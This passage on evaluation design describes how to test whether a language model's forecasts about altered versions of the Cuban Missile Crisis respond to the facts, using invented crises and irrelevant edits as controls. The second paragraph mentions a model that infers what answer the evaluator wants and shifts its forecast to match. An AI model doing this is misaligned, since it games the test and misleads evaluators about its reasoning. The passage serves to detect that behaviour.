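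The size of the forecast's movement is more informative. An evaluator could make the same change to the facts of an invented crisis and see whether the model's forecast moves further there. If it moves by 20 points in the invented crisis and 10 in the Cuban one, the model's memory of the actual outcome may be limiting how far the second forecast moves. The two crises would have to be similar in other respects, since the same fact can matter more in one situation than in another.

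A model might also notice that a detail about a famous crisis is false, infer that the evaluator wants a different answer, and change its forecast without working out the consequences. Evaluators can help detect this by making irrelevant changes, such as renaming a Soviet ship or moving a White House meeting by an hour, and checking that the forecast stays about the same.

The evaluator must also know which way the answer should change. More Soviet troops in Cuba might make Khrushchev bolder, or more anxious to avoid a battle in which thousands of them could die. Ideally, the evaluator would write down the expected direction before seeing any answers, and leave out changes on which experts disagree.
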